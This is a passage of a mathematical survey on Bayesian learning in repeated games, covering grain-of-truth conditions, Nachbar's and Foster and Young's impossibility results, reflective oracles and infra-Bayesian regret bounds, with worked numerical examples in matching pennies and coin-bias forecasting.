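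Game theorists usually study this problem in repeated games. In every round, two players choose actions at the same time and then see each other's choices. Each player knows its own payoff function but not the other's. It also has a belief about the other's strategy (a policy for the game), which amounts to a forecast of the other's next action after every record of play. Each player follows the strategy with the highest expected discounted payoff under its forecast.

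In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players learn to predict each other if each belief contains a grain of truth about the opponent's strategy. The actual history measure is then absolutely continuous with respect to each player's forecast, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. Eventually each player chooses a best response to an almost correct forecast, and for every $\varepsilon>0$ their play comes close to that of an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. The survey *Belief Learning* points out that the forecasts need only be right about what actually happens. A player can stay wrong forever about how its opponent would respond to a move the player never makes.

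Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give a small example in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player believes that the other will cooperate until some round $t$, possibly infinite, or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. The best response to any such belief is a strategy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. If the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class. A player who might be facing tit for tat can have a reason to cooperate after a defection, to see whether cooperation resumes, and none of the original strategies does this.

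### Best responses that the beliefs leave out

John Nachbar argued in a series of papers from 1997 on that this is the usual situation. In matching pennies, for example, A wins if the two players show the same side of a coin, and B wins if they show different sides. Suppose each player thinks the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias and has a uniform prior over the bias. Each then forecasts with Laplace's rule and chooses whichever side has the higher expected payoff. Except when there is an exact tie, this choice is deterministic and changes with the forecast, so neither player behaves like the biased coin the other expects.

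In the long run each player shows heads in about half the rounds, so both forecasts tend to 0.5, but the actual probability of each move is 0 or 1. After 100 rounds in which B has shown 50 heads, A's prior mixture gives B's record a probability of about $10^{-31}$, although B was certain to produce it. An outsider who looked only at the frequencies would conclude that the players had reached the game's equilibrium, in which both choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

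Nachbar's general result concerns sets of strategies that the players might consider. He asks for three properties:

- **Learnability.** If the players use any strategies from the sets, they learn to predict each other's play.
- **Diversity.** If a set contains a strategy, it also contains simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with the actions renamed.
- **Consistency.** Each player's set contains a best response to that player's own belief.

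For a large class of games that includes matching pennies, no beliefs satisfy all three. Suppose that A's best response is a deterministic strategy in A's set. Diversity means that B's set contains a strategy that always shows the opposite side. Learnability means that A would learn to predict this opponent and see that it was losing every round, so A's strategy would no longer be a best response. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, follows Nachbar in calling this opponent an "evil twin". Enlarging the sets does not help. If each player believes that the other remembers only the last $k$ rounds, the best response needs a longer memory. If the sets contain all strategies, they satisfy diversity and consistency, but no belief makes them learnable.

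The result does not rule out convergence among players with less diverse beliefs. According to *Belief Learning*, it implies only that beliefs that are both learnable and consistent must already be partly coordinated, because they exclude some strategies that diversity would require.

### Matching pennies with unknown prizes

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, place no restrictions of this kind on beliefs. They replace the stakes in matching pennies with prizes. If both players show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes these prizes or minds paying for them.

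Suppose first that both players care only about the current round. If both choose a side with certainty and forecast well, A expects to match B's choice and B expects to avoid A's, but they cannot both be right. Both players can therefore forecast well only if at least one of them randomises. A rational player randomises only when its two actions have exactly the same expected payoff.

Whether they do depends on the player's tastes. Suppose B forecasts heads from A with probability 0.55, values the chips at 1 and values buying either prize at −1. Showing heads is worth $0.55\times(-1)+0.45\times1=-0.1$ to B. Showing tails is worth $0.55c-0.45$, where $c$ is the value of the coke. The two are equal only if $c=7/11$, which has probability 0 if nature draws $c$ from a continuous density. James Jordan observed in 1993 that the same holds for every forecast B could make. B's forecast depends only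 on B's initial belief and the record of play, and there are only countably many finite records, so the probability that B is ever indifferent is also 0. In every round, therefore, both players choose a side with certainty and at least one of them forecasts badly.

Jordan's argument applies only to short-sighted players. Foster and Young extend it to players with any discount factors below 1, under the following assumptions:

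- The original game is a finite two-player zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action positive probability.
- Before the first round, nature adds an independent random amount to every payoff, drawn from a continuous density on an interval of small length $\lambda$. Both players know the density, but each sees only its own payoffs.
- After every record, each player maximises its expected discounted payoff exactly.
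- The forecasts depend only on the actions that both players have observed.

Foster and Young conclude that for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, the average squared error of at least one player's forecasts does not tend to 0, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. Since every way of forecasting corresponds to some Bayesian belief, the theorem covers every learning rule that satisfies the last assumption. They also derive a weaker result for any finite game whose payoffs are perturbed by normally distributed errors. For almost all realised payoffs, there is a positive probability that someone never learns to predict.

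Patience makes the proof harder for two reasons. Patient players might use threats and promises that are predictable without any randomisation. A patient player's indifference is also no longer a linear equation in its payoffs, because its future plans depend on the payoffs too. For matching pennies with payoffs near 1 and $-1$, the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that both players learned to predict with positive probability. Then after some record, both would very probably forecast almost perfectly for the next $m$ rounds, for any $m$ we like.
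2. By tossing a fair coin in every round, each player can secure an expected payoff of at least $-\lambda/2$. The two players' payoffs add up to almost 0. If their forecasts are good, then neither can expect much more than 0.
3. Both players must therefore randomise. If A were almost certain to show heads, B would know it, and could win the current round and toss a fair coin in all later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, this plan would be worth about 0.1 to B, which is too much if $\lambda$ is small enough. The same reasoning applies in each of the $m$ rounds.
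4. A player that randomises in all $m$ rounds is indifferent between showing heads $m$ times and showing tails $m$ times, if it plays optimally afterwards in both cases. Now add an amount $w$ to both of its payoffs for heads. This directly raises the value of the first plan, and affects the rest of the comparison only through rounds after the $m$th. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $m=50$, those rounds carry only 0.5 per cent of the weight. For large enough $m$, the difference between the plans strictly increases with $w$, so at most one value of $w$ makes the player indifferent.
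5. Under a continuous density, that value has probability 0. There are only countably many records, so the probability that any of them makes a player indifferent in this way is also 0.

A similar argument shows that when $\lambda$ is small, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game requires both players to randomise in every round. Since the players do not do this, their play cannot approach an equilibrium either.

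### From bad forecasts to singular measures

Foster and Young do not express their theorem in terms of singular measures, but we can derive the connection from the conditional affinity criterion. Fix the realised payoffs and a game with two actions. Let $q_t$ be the actual probability that the opponent shows heads in round $t$, $p_t$ the player's forecast of it, and $\rho_t$ the affinity between the two distributions. The player knows its own strategy, so only the opponent's actions contribute to the loss of affinity. Affinity and total variation distance satisfy $1-\rho_t\ge\tfrac12(p_t-q_t)^2$, which gives

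$$\sum_{t\le T}(1-\rho_t)\;\ge\;\frac12\sum_{t\le T}(p_t-q_t)^2.$$

If the average squared error does not tend to 0, then for some $c>0$ the right side exceeds $cT$ for arbitrarily large $T$, so the sum on the left is infinite. By the theorem, this happens to at least one player on almost every history.

If it always happens to the same player, the actual history measure is singular to that player's forecast. The player who fails might also vary from one history to another. In that case the histories on which A's sum is finite and those on which B's sum is finite hardly overlap, so the absolutely continuous shares of the actual measure with respect to the two forecasts add up to at most 1. The actual measure cannot be absolutely continuous with respect to both forecasts, and Kalai and Lehrer's condition fails. (If a player gives probability 0 to an action that then occurs, singularity on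 that history is immediate.)

We can see the failure directly when the players are short-sighted. B loses a round when both show the same side, and A loses when they show different sides. The loser must have given the other player's actual choice a probability of at most about one half, so the loser's affinity falls by about 0.29 or more. Over infinitely many rounds, at least one player's forecast gives the actual history probability 0.

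Foster and Young's game presents a worse problem than singularity alone, because even almost weak merging fails and a player may never learn to forecast the next move well on average. Laplace's rule can still forecast the next toss accurately despite singularity.

### Beliefs that are right on average

The theorem covers all beliefs, including the best a player could have before learning its opponent's payoffs. A player with rational-expectations beliefs knows how every possible opponent would play and correctly updates the probabilities of their payoffs after each move. Its forecast is then exactly right on average over the opponents that remain possible. Foster and Young's result implies that this forecast is still wrong for almost every actual opponent.

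A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose nature draws a number $\theta$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ summarises B's payoffs. B shows heads in round $k$ if the $k$th binary digit of $\theta$ is 0 and tails if it is 1. A knows this rule but not $\theta$. A's forecast is always 0.5, as with the earlier uniform prior over all deterministic sequences. But $\theta$ determines which side B shows in every round, so A's forecast is always off by 0.5, whatever $\theta$ is.

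A's forecast is the average of the measures $P_\theta$. An event with probability 0 under the average also has probability 0 under $P_\theta$ for almost every $\theta$, but the exceptions can depend on the event. Here the event that a given opponent's sequence occurs has probability 0 under the average and probability 1 under that opponent's measure, so every opponent's measure is singular to the average.

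A still learns B's payoffs. After 20 rounds, A knows $\theta$ to within one millionth, and the posterior concentrates around the true value, as Doob's theorem implies. If an agent's next action depends on ever finer details of its values, an observer can therefore learn those values to any desired accuracy without getting better at predicting the action. *Belief Learning* describes the same pattern in matching pennies with a continuous density of payoffs, where each player learns more and more about the other's payoffs but never enough to work out the other's next move.

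The result would be different if only finitely many payoffs were possible. Suppose that B has one of 1,000 equally probable payoff functions and never randomises. Whenever A gives B's actual move a probability of one half or less, the posterior probability of B's true payoff function at least doubles. This can happen at most nine times, because a tenth doubling would raise the posterior above 1. More generally, Kalai and Lehrer showed that if the realised payoffs have positive prior probability, a player who learns to predict on average also comes to predict its actual opponent.

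### Reflective oracles

Guaranteeing a grain of truth requires a class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs over that class. Programs cannot simply simulate each other, because A's program would simulate B's program simulating A's, without end. Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this regress. An oracle is a device that a program can consult about things it could not compute itself. A program queries a reflective oracle about whether a program $T$, on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller, but may answer at random if the two are equal.

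A program can also query a reflective oracle about its own output. Suppose a program queries whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be false. The oracle instead answers yes half the time and no half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that value the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

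Leike and colleagues use the class of all environments that programs with access to one such oracle can generate. Its prior mixture belongs to the class, because the oracle also fills in the missing probabilities of programs that never halt. To choose between two actions whose values lie between 0 and 1, an agent uses a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(V(\text{heads})-V(\text{tails})+1\big)$$

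and asks whether this exceeds one half. If heads is worth 0.6 and tails 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the answer is yes and the agent shows heads. If the two values are equal, the oracle's answer may be random, and so the agent may randomise too. Since the agent only needs a program and the oracle, its strategy is one that other agents of the same kind consider possible.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) fill gaps in this argument in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The team, which includes two of the three people who wrote the 2016 paper, acknowledges that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They construct a mixed strategy $\zeta$ that belongs to the class. For each strategy in the class, $\zeta$ gives every record at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that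 the record has under that strategy. In any repeated game with computable payoffs, players who use $\zeta$ to forecast each opponent and respond optimally come to play almost like an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up randomising almost equally between heads and tails.

The construction drops the part of Nachbar's diversity condition that Wyeth and colleagues call purity. Purity requires that, for every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the randomising one gives at least some fixed probability. They describe a strategy that violates this. In round $t$ it uses the oracle to find what the $t$th program on a list of all programs is likely to do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each of them at some point takes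 an action that this strategy never takes.

This result drops Foster and Young's assumption that payoffs have a continuous density. There are only countably many computable payoff functions, so a continuous density gives them a total probability of 0. A theorem about almost all payoffs can therefore fail for every computable one, so the two results do not contradict each other. Exact indifference also no longer requires a coincidence. Wyeth and colleagues argue that the oracle has enough influence on the mixture to make the values of two actions exactly equal, because it determines the forecasts for programs that never halt.

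Restricting payoffs to computable ones seems a minor limitation, since nobody could write down any others. Assuming that all players use the same oracle is more demanding. Different reflective oracles resolve ties and non-halting programs differently, so a player with one oracle may give no weight to the strategy of a player with another. A shared oracle therefore coordinates the players' beliefs before the game starts, as *Belief Learning* leads us to expect. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it may be reasonable for members of the same culture or for the parts of a single mind.

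Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to each of the oracle's answers. The program searches through a tree of partial oracles, each covering a finite number of questions to finite precision, and backtracks when it finds that one has no consistent extension. Its output never shows how close the current guess is to the final answer.

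### Unknown games and self-prediction

Players who must also learn the rules of the game can fail to reach an equilibrium even when their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies, where the players see only their own rewards of 0 or 1 and do not know that they have an opponent. Player 1's dogmatic prior makes it repeat heads, heads, tails forever, and player 2's makes it always show heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 one third. Either could win every round by changing strategy, but both expect disaster if they deviate. Each gives the truth positive probability and correctly predicts its own rewards, yet they never approach an equilibrium.

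Players who use Thompson sampling instead of best responses keep exploring. Wyeth and colleagues prove that for any computable game, even a single infinite game that never repeats, there are limit-computable Thompson sampling strategies under which the probability that each player is playing an $\varepsilon$-best response tends to 1. This result requires neither the continuous density nor the assumption that players exactly maximise their expected payoffs. The equilibrium is also weaker, because players need not learn what would happen after moves they do not make.

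*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) has agents predict their own actions too. The prior is over universes instead of environments, where a universe is a measure on the agent's observations and actions together. An agent can then treat its own action as evidence about what similar agents will do. The prior covers all computable universes, and reflective oracles again provide the grain of truth.

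In Foster and Young's model, a player's forecast of its opponent's next move does not depend on the player's own next move. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption, along with the continuous density. Letting the forecast depend on the player's own move can change what similar agents do in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 0. An agent that thinks the other will make the same choice with probability $q$ expects a payoff of $3q$ from cooperating and $q+4(1-q)$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $q$ is above $2/3$. A player whose forecast does not depend on its own choice always defects in a single round.

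Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria instead of Nash equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. Beliefs that the agent's experience never tests may be wrong. For example, an agent that always cooperates because it expects the other to mirror a defection never finds out whether the other would do so.

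### Approximate optimisation and coordination games

Another way around Foster and Young's theorem is to keep the perturbed payoffs but give up exact optimisation. For a given $\varepsilon>0$, *Bayesian Learning, Smooth Approximate Optimal Behavior, and Convergence to ε‐Nash Equilibrium* (Noguchi, 2015) constructs a single profile of priors with which play almost surely converges to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium for any finite game with slightly perturbed payoffs and any discount factor below 1. An earlier working paper, *Bayesian Learning with Bounded Rationality* (Noguchi, 2006), describes the players' smooth approximate optimisation as a form of bounded rationality.

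Under a smooth rule, the probability of an action changes gradually with its expected payoff, as it does for the exponential chooser. Suppose that A forecasts heads from B with probability 0.52 and that winning and losing are worth 1 and $-1$. Heads is then worth 0.08 more to A than tails. An exact maximiser always shows heads, but an exponential chooser with a precision of 5 does so with probability 0.6 and expects to earn only 0.032 less per round. A can therefore randomise without being exactly indifferent, and B's forecast of A can be right. Foster and Young's impossibility result thus depends on players responding fully to arbitrarily small differences in payoff, whereas Nachbar's also holds for players who only approximately optimise.

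Norman questions Nachbar's learnability condition instead. For play to converge, players need to learn to predict only the play that their optimal strategies produce, not every combination of strategies in the sets. In a game where both players earn 0 if they show the same side and a positive amount if they show different sides, an evil twin who always copied A's choice would hurt itself as much as it hurt A. Rational players who predicted each other would never behave like this, so A doesn't need to be able to learn such a strategy. Under Norman's weaker condition, only what he calls an "evil genius", an opponent who gains by defeating A, can cause trouble.

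Norman shows that this weaker condition makes rational learning possible in many coordination games. The problem remains in matching pennies, where the opponent does gain by defeating A, and Norman associates it with equilibria in which players randomise over all their actions. His result therefore keeps the assumption in Foster and Young's theorem that players are rational but drops the assumption that their interests are opposed.

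Coordination can succeed even when the truth is singular to the players' priors. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they show the same side and 0 otherwise, both forecast with Laplace's rule, and both happen to show heads in the first round. They then show heads forever, and after 100 rounds each forecasts heads with probability $101/102$. The actual measure is singular to both forecasts, as it is for any fixed bias under a uniform prior. But the affinity lost per round falls to about $1/(2n)$ after $n$ rounds, while in matching pennies at least one player's forecast loses about 0.29 or more every round.

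Some practical methods assume a grain of truth. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, give their agent a finite list of possible types for another agent and assume that the true type is on it. A type can itself be a learning algorithm, with unknown settings such as its rate of random exploration. While the agent is still estimating these settings, a wrong estimate can make it rule out the true type forever. This happens if it temporarily estimates the exploration rate as 0 and the other agent then makes a single exploratory move, which has probability 0 under that estimate. Albrecht and Stone prevent this by replacing zero probabilities with very small ones.

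### What successful prediction reveals about values

The players in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem learn strategies but may learn very little about the payoffs behind them. Wyeth and colleagues remark that a player in their model would have no use for its opponent's payoff function, because it does not assume that the opponent plays optimally. In the coordination game, A learns to predict B almost perfectly. But B would keep showing heads under any payoffs that make heads the best reply to heads, whether B prefers to match on heads or on tails.

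When players randomise, how often a player makes each choice can even reflect the other player's values instead of their own. In equilibrium, A must randomise so that B is indifferent between B's options. If B values the coke at $7/11$ and B's other payoffs are as before, A shows heads 55 per cent of the time whatever A's own payoffs are, as long as A still wants to match. Watching A's choices in this equilibrium therefore reveals how much B likes coke, but nothing about what A likes.

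A can learn more about B's values when B is a smooth chooser. Suppose that B cares only about the current round, correctly forecasts A's frequency of heads $p$, and is an exponential chooser with a precision of 5, which A knows. Let $d_H$ be how much more B earns from heads than from tails when A shows heads, and $d_T$ the same difference when A shows tails. B's log-odds of showing heads are then $5\,[\,p\,d_H+(1-p)\,d_T\,]$. With the payoffs above, B shows heads with probability 0.50 when $p=0.55$ and about 0.71 when $p=0.5$. Each probability gives A one equation, and A can solve the two to find $d_T=2$ and $d_H\approx-1.64$. If A always played the same mixture, it would have only one equation for two unknowns, so A has to vary its own behaviour to learn B's values.

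## Choosing a prior or a learning rule that copes with singularity

No finite record shows whether the truth is singular to a learner's prior, so the learner has to guard against singularity when choosing the prior. The protection available depends on which candidates the learner wants to cover and how far ahead they need to forecast.

### A countable list with positive weights

The simplest safeguard is to list the candidates and give each one positive weight. If the truth $P$ is on the list with weight $w$, then $\xi(h)\ge w\,P(h)$ for every record $h$, so someone who knew the truth could never outpredict the learner by more than a factor of $1/w$. Taking logarithms and averaging under $P$ gives

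$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_P[K_t]=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\ln\frac{P(h_n)}{\xi(h_n)}\Big]\le\ln\frac1w,$$

where $K_t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true forecast of observation $t$ to the learner's. The equality holds because, as before, the divergence at each step is the expected increase in $\ln(P/\xi)$. Since the right side does not depend on $n$, it bounds the learner's total expected loss over the whole future.

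If the truth has weight $2^{-100}$, the learner's extra loss is therefore at most $100\ln2\approx69.3$ nats (units of loss measured in natural logarithms). By Pinsker's inequality, the expected sum of the squared errors in its one-step forecasts is at most half that, so on average no more than 3,466 forecasts are wrong by 0.1 or more. The bound does not limit how late these errors can come. Halving every weight to make room for a second list of candidates adds only 0.69 nats to the bound.

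Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, extends the bound to data from any source, including one not on the list of candidates. The mixture's expected total loss exceeds that of any candidate by at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is that candidate's prior weight. The mixture can still predict badly if every candidate does. The learner who considered only biases 0.5 and 0.9 when the true bias was 0.7 has an expected total loss at most $\ln 2$ above that of the candidate 0.5, but that candidate's expected loss is 0.082 nats per toss.

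That learner became certain of a false candidate, and nothing in its posterior revealed the error. Comparing its mixture with a rival forecaster fixed before the data arrive can reveal it. If a candidate with weight $w$ is true, Ville's inequality implies that the probability that the rival ever assigns the record at least $c$ times the mixture's probability is at most $1/(cw)$. With two equally weighted candidates, a ratio of 200 is evidence against both at the 1 per cent level. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, Laplace's rule assigns the record about 850 times the probability that this learner's mixture does.

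A mixture over a countable list can also forecast well when the truth is not on the list. Suppose that the true bias is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.7071$ and the list contains every rational bias. Over a million tosses, the candidate 0.7 loses about 120 nats, but the candidate 0.707 loses only about 0.03. If 0.707 has a weight of one in a million, the mixture loses at most $13.8+0.03$ nats. The truth is still singular to the mixture, but the average error of the next-toss forecasts tends to 0. Ryabko describes a similar mixture, with one component for each length of memory, that predicts every stationary process (one whose probabilities do not depend on when the observer starts watching).

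### Mixtures over all computable environments

A learner who does not know which environments to consider can include every environment that a computer program can generate. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a universal mixture in 1964. A common choice of weight is $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. If an environment has a 100-bit program, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that environment's by at most 69.3 nats.

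No program can compute the forecasts of such a mixture. Suppose a program produced good forecasts for every computable environment. A second program could run the first one and always print the symbol to which it assigns the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gives each of its symbols a probability of at most about one half and never improves. Ryabko uses the same construction to show that no predictor, computable or not, can learn every deterministic sequence. He adds that even a universal mixture would be the ultimate predictor only for someone who believes that all probabilities in the world are computable.

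Any real learner has to approximate the universal mixture, and the approximation may fail without the learner noticing. Comparing it with simple predictors can reveal a failure. The exact mixture gives every record at least $2^{-K}$ times the probability that a predictor with a $K$-bit program gives it. The approximation violates this bound if a predictor with a 20-bit program gives the record more than $2^{20}$ (about a million) times the probability that the approximation does.

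Incomputability also makes it hard for agents that use such mixtures to represent one another. An agent that acts on an incomputable mixture may follow an incomputable strategy, which is outside the class its own prior covers. A similar problem arises if the class is limited to fast programs, because the agent then has to consider more programs than any program in the class has time to run. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, argue that assuming the class contains the true environment works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment, and fails when the environment contains agents of similar or greater power. Reflective oracles avoid this problem under the conditions described earlier, but Kosoy and Pathak still regard finding a general and natural class that avoids it as an open problem.

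### Continuous priors

A continuous prior gives every single candidate probability 0, so the bound $\ln(1/w)$ is infinite. Schwartz's condition replaces the weight of the truth with the weight of its neighbourhood. Suppose that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, and let $m_\varepsilon$ be the prior probability of the candidates whose divergence from the truth is less than $\varepsilon$ per observation. Then

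$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\ln\frac{P(h_n)}{\xi(h_n)}\Big]\le n\varepsilon+\ln\frac1{m_\varepsilon}.$$

The mixture gives each record at least $m_\varepsilon$ times its average probability under these nearby candidates. Since the divergence is convex, forecasting with that average gives an expected loss of at most $n\varepsilon$. If $m_\varepsilon$ is positive for every $\varepsilon > 0$, we can choose $\varepsilon$ as small as we like, so the expected loss per observation tends to 0.

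With a uniform prior over the bias of a coin whose true bias is 0.7, the nearby candidates for $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ lie within about 0.00065 of the truth and have a prior probability of about 0.0013. The bound for a million tosses is therefore $1+6.6=7.6$ nats, and the actual expected loss is about 6.3 nats. This loss grows without limit, but it would take more than $10^{60}$ tosses to pass 69.3 nats, the bound for a countable prior that gives the truth a weight of $2^{-100}$. For any realistic amount of data, the continuous prior loses far less than that countable prior.

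To identify the truth as well as predict, the learner needs Schwartz's other condition, which requires tests that separate the truth from all candidates outside a given neighbourhood of the truth, with error probabilities that tend to 0 uniformly over those candidates. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) points out that Schwartz's theorem has an advantage over Doob's because it covers every truth that meets its conditions, with no exceptional set. *Criteria for posterior consistency* (2013) strengthens the conclusion for suitable models to posterior concentration in Kullback–Leibler divergence itself, without a stronger condition on the prior.

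A learner can check a prior by calculating $m_\varepsilon$ for some plausible truths. If $m_\varepsilon$ is 0 for one of them, the posterior may converge to a false candidate, as in the earlier example of waiting times. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* describes a more extreme case, in which the prior gives positive probability to every weakly open set of parameters, but the posterior converges to the truth only for a meagre set of them. That prior gives zero probability to some Kullback–Leibler neighbourhoods.

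A prior that fails this check may still work. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* describes a model in which no prior meets Schwartz's condition. For a simpler example, suppose numbers are drawn uniformly from an interval of length 1 with an unknown starting point. The divergence between the uniform distributions on any two different intervals is infinite, because each interval contains values that the other excludes, so $m_\varepsilon$ is 0 for every continuous prior. But as the sample grows, the smallest and largest observations approach the ends of the interval, and the posterior will concentrate around the true starting point if the prior has positive density everywhere.

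### Whether another method could do better

Continuous priors give up strong merging, and one might suspect that a cleverer, non-Bayesian method could keep it. Ryabko proves that this is impossible. If any predictor at all merges strongly with every measure in a class $\mathcal C$, then a Bayesian mixture of countably many members of $\mathcal C$ does so too. The proof constructs the mixture:

1. Let $\rho$ be the predictor that succeeds. By the converse of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, every $\mu$ in $\mathcal C$ has a density with respect to $\rho$. Let $T_\mu$ be the set of histories on which this density is positive. Then $\mu(T_\mu)=1$ and $\rho(T_\mu)>0$.
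2. Choose $\mu_1$ so that $\rho(T_{\mu_1})$ is nearly as large as possible. Then choose $\mu_2$ so that $T_{\mu_2}$ adds nearly as much new $\rho$-probability as possible, and continue in the same way.
3. The added amounts sum to at most 1, so they tend to 0. No $\mu$ in $\mathcal C$ can therefore have a part of $T_\mu$ with positive $\rho$-probability outside the union of the chosen sets.
4. If $\mu(A)>0$ for some event $A$, then $A$ overlaps one of the chosen sets $T_{\mu_k}$ with positive $\rho$-probability, so $\mu_k(A)>0$. Any mixture that gives every $\mu_k$ positive weight also gives $A$ positive probability, so $\mu$ is absolutely continuous with respect to the mixture, which merges strongly with it.

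The class needs no special structure, and the mixture succeeds for every member, not just almost every member. Such a mixture exists exactly when some countable subset of $\mathcal C$ comes arbitrarily close to every member in total variation distance. Coins of different bias are at distance 1 from one another, so no forecasting rule, Bayesian or not, merges strongly with every coin.

Ryabko has a similar theorem for next-observation forecasts. For any class and any predictor, some countable mixture of the class loses at most about $8\ln n$ nats more than the predictor over $n$ observations, whichever member generates the data. For a million observations this is about 111 nats, plus smaller terms, or roughly 0.0001 per observation. No constant could replace the logarithm in general. Ryabko's example is the class from Belot's argument, the sequences that are all tails from some point on, with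 a fair coin as the competing predictor. Any mixture of these sequences gives little weight to those whose last head comes very late. So for infinitely many $n$, the mixture loses more than the fair coin over the first $n$ tosses of some sequence in the class, by an amount that grows without bound.

This defence of Bayesian methods depends on the truth being in the class. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) studies learners who assume nothing about the truth and want only to forecast as well as the best member of a class. For some classes, some predictor's average extra loss tends to 0 whatever process generates the data, but no Bayesian mixture over the class achieves this. According to *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016), every such mixture has an average extra loss of at least some fixed positive amount on some data. Ryabko concludes that one should enlarge the class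 until it includes the true process, even if no predictor can then bring the average loss to 0. In the intermediate case, where some member of the class is known to predict the actual data well, a mixture can match all such members if any predictor can.

### Sets of measures

A learner may be unable to enlarge the class enough. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot that can predict how objects move but has no reliable probabilities for what people will do. Their solution belongs to infra-Bayesianism, an approach that replaces single probability measures with sets of them. A candidate model $M$ assigns each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. In each round, nature may use any distribution in the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened. The model is true if the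 actual distribution always lies in the set. Regret compares the agent's rewards $r$ over $T$ rounds with the best worst case that a true model allows:

$$T\max_a\min_{p\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_p[r(a,o)]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\le T}r(a_t,o_t)\Big].$$

The earlier bet wins 1 on heads and loses 1.50 on tails. Suppose one model allows any bias between 0.65 and 0.75 on each toss. Accepting the bet is then worth at least $0.65-0.35\times1.5=0.125$, so if the model is true, an agent with sublinear regret earns at least 0.125 per round in the long run, however the bias moves within this range. Many environments that fit the model are mutually singular, such as those with different constant biases, but the agent does not need to find out which one it is in.

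A wider set gives a weaker guarantee. If the only true model allows biases from 0.5 to 0.9, the bet loses 0.25 per round in the worst case, so the agent is guaranteed only the 0 it gets by refusing. Someone who knew that the bias was 0.7 would accept and earn 0.25 per round.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm has two parts. The first makes forecasts by simulating a prediction market with a bettor for each model. If a model is true, its bettor reliably profits whenever the market's forecast is far from the model's set. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the market's odds so that total wealth never changes. Since no bettor can win more than all the wealth, both kinds of error remain limited. The second part chooses actions at random, with probabilities that balance earning reward now against distinguishing the models. The decision-estimation coefficient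 measures how well the best choice of probabilities can do this.

With $N$ models and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, the expected squared Hellinger distances from the forecasts to the true model's set sum to at most $\ln(2N/\delta)$, however many rounds there are. This bound plays the same role as $\ln(1/w)$ for a single true measure. For 1,000 models and $\delta=0.001$, the bound is about 14.5. For these values, overestimated rewards and the chance of failure add about 0.007 per round to the regret over a million rounds, and the rest depends on the decision-estimation coefficient. Appel and Kosoy prove that if this coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of the permitted error, no algorithm can keep regret below a power of $T$ with a fixed exponent less than 1. If the coefficient shrinks fast enough and the forecasts are good enough, their algorithm achieves such a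 bound.

Their algorithm discards each model once the total distance from the forecasts to that model's set exceeds the bound. If it discards all of them, this is a warning that either no model was true or an event with probability at most $\delta$ has occurred.

Computation is a serious obstacle. For episodes with finitely many states and actions, Appel and Kosoy reduce the growth of regret from about $T^{2/3}$ to about $\sqrt T$, but their algorithm is not efficient. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of about $\sqrt T$ for a special case, in which actions and outcomes lie in balls and each model consists of linear constraints on the average outcome. They show that several small generalisations are NP-hard. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a first working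 agent for small problems without states, and reports that it has lower worst-case regret than classical agents.

Sets of measures do not remove traps either. In the earlier bad environment, even the safe action earns 0 once the agent has taken the risky one. A true model must be right after every record, so it must allow a reward of 0 for the safe action. The best worst-case reward is then 0, which makes the guarantee trivial.

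### Hypotheses that stop predicting

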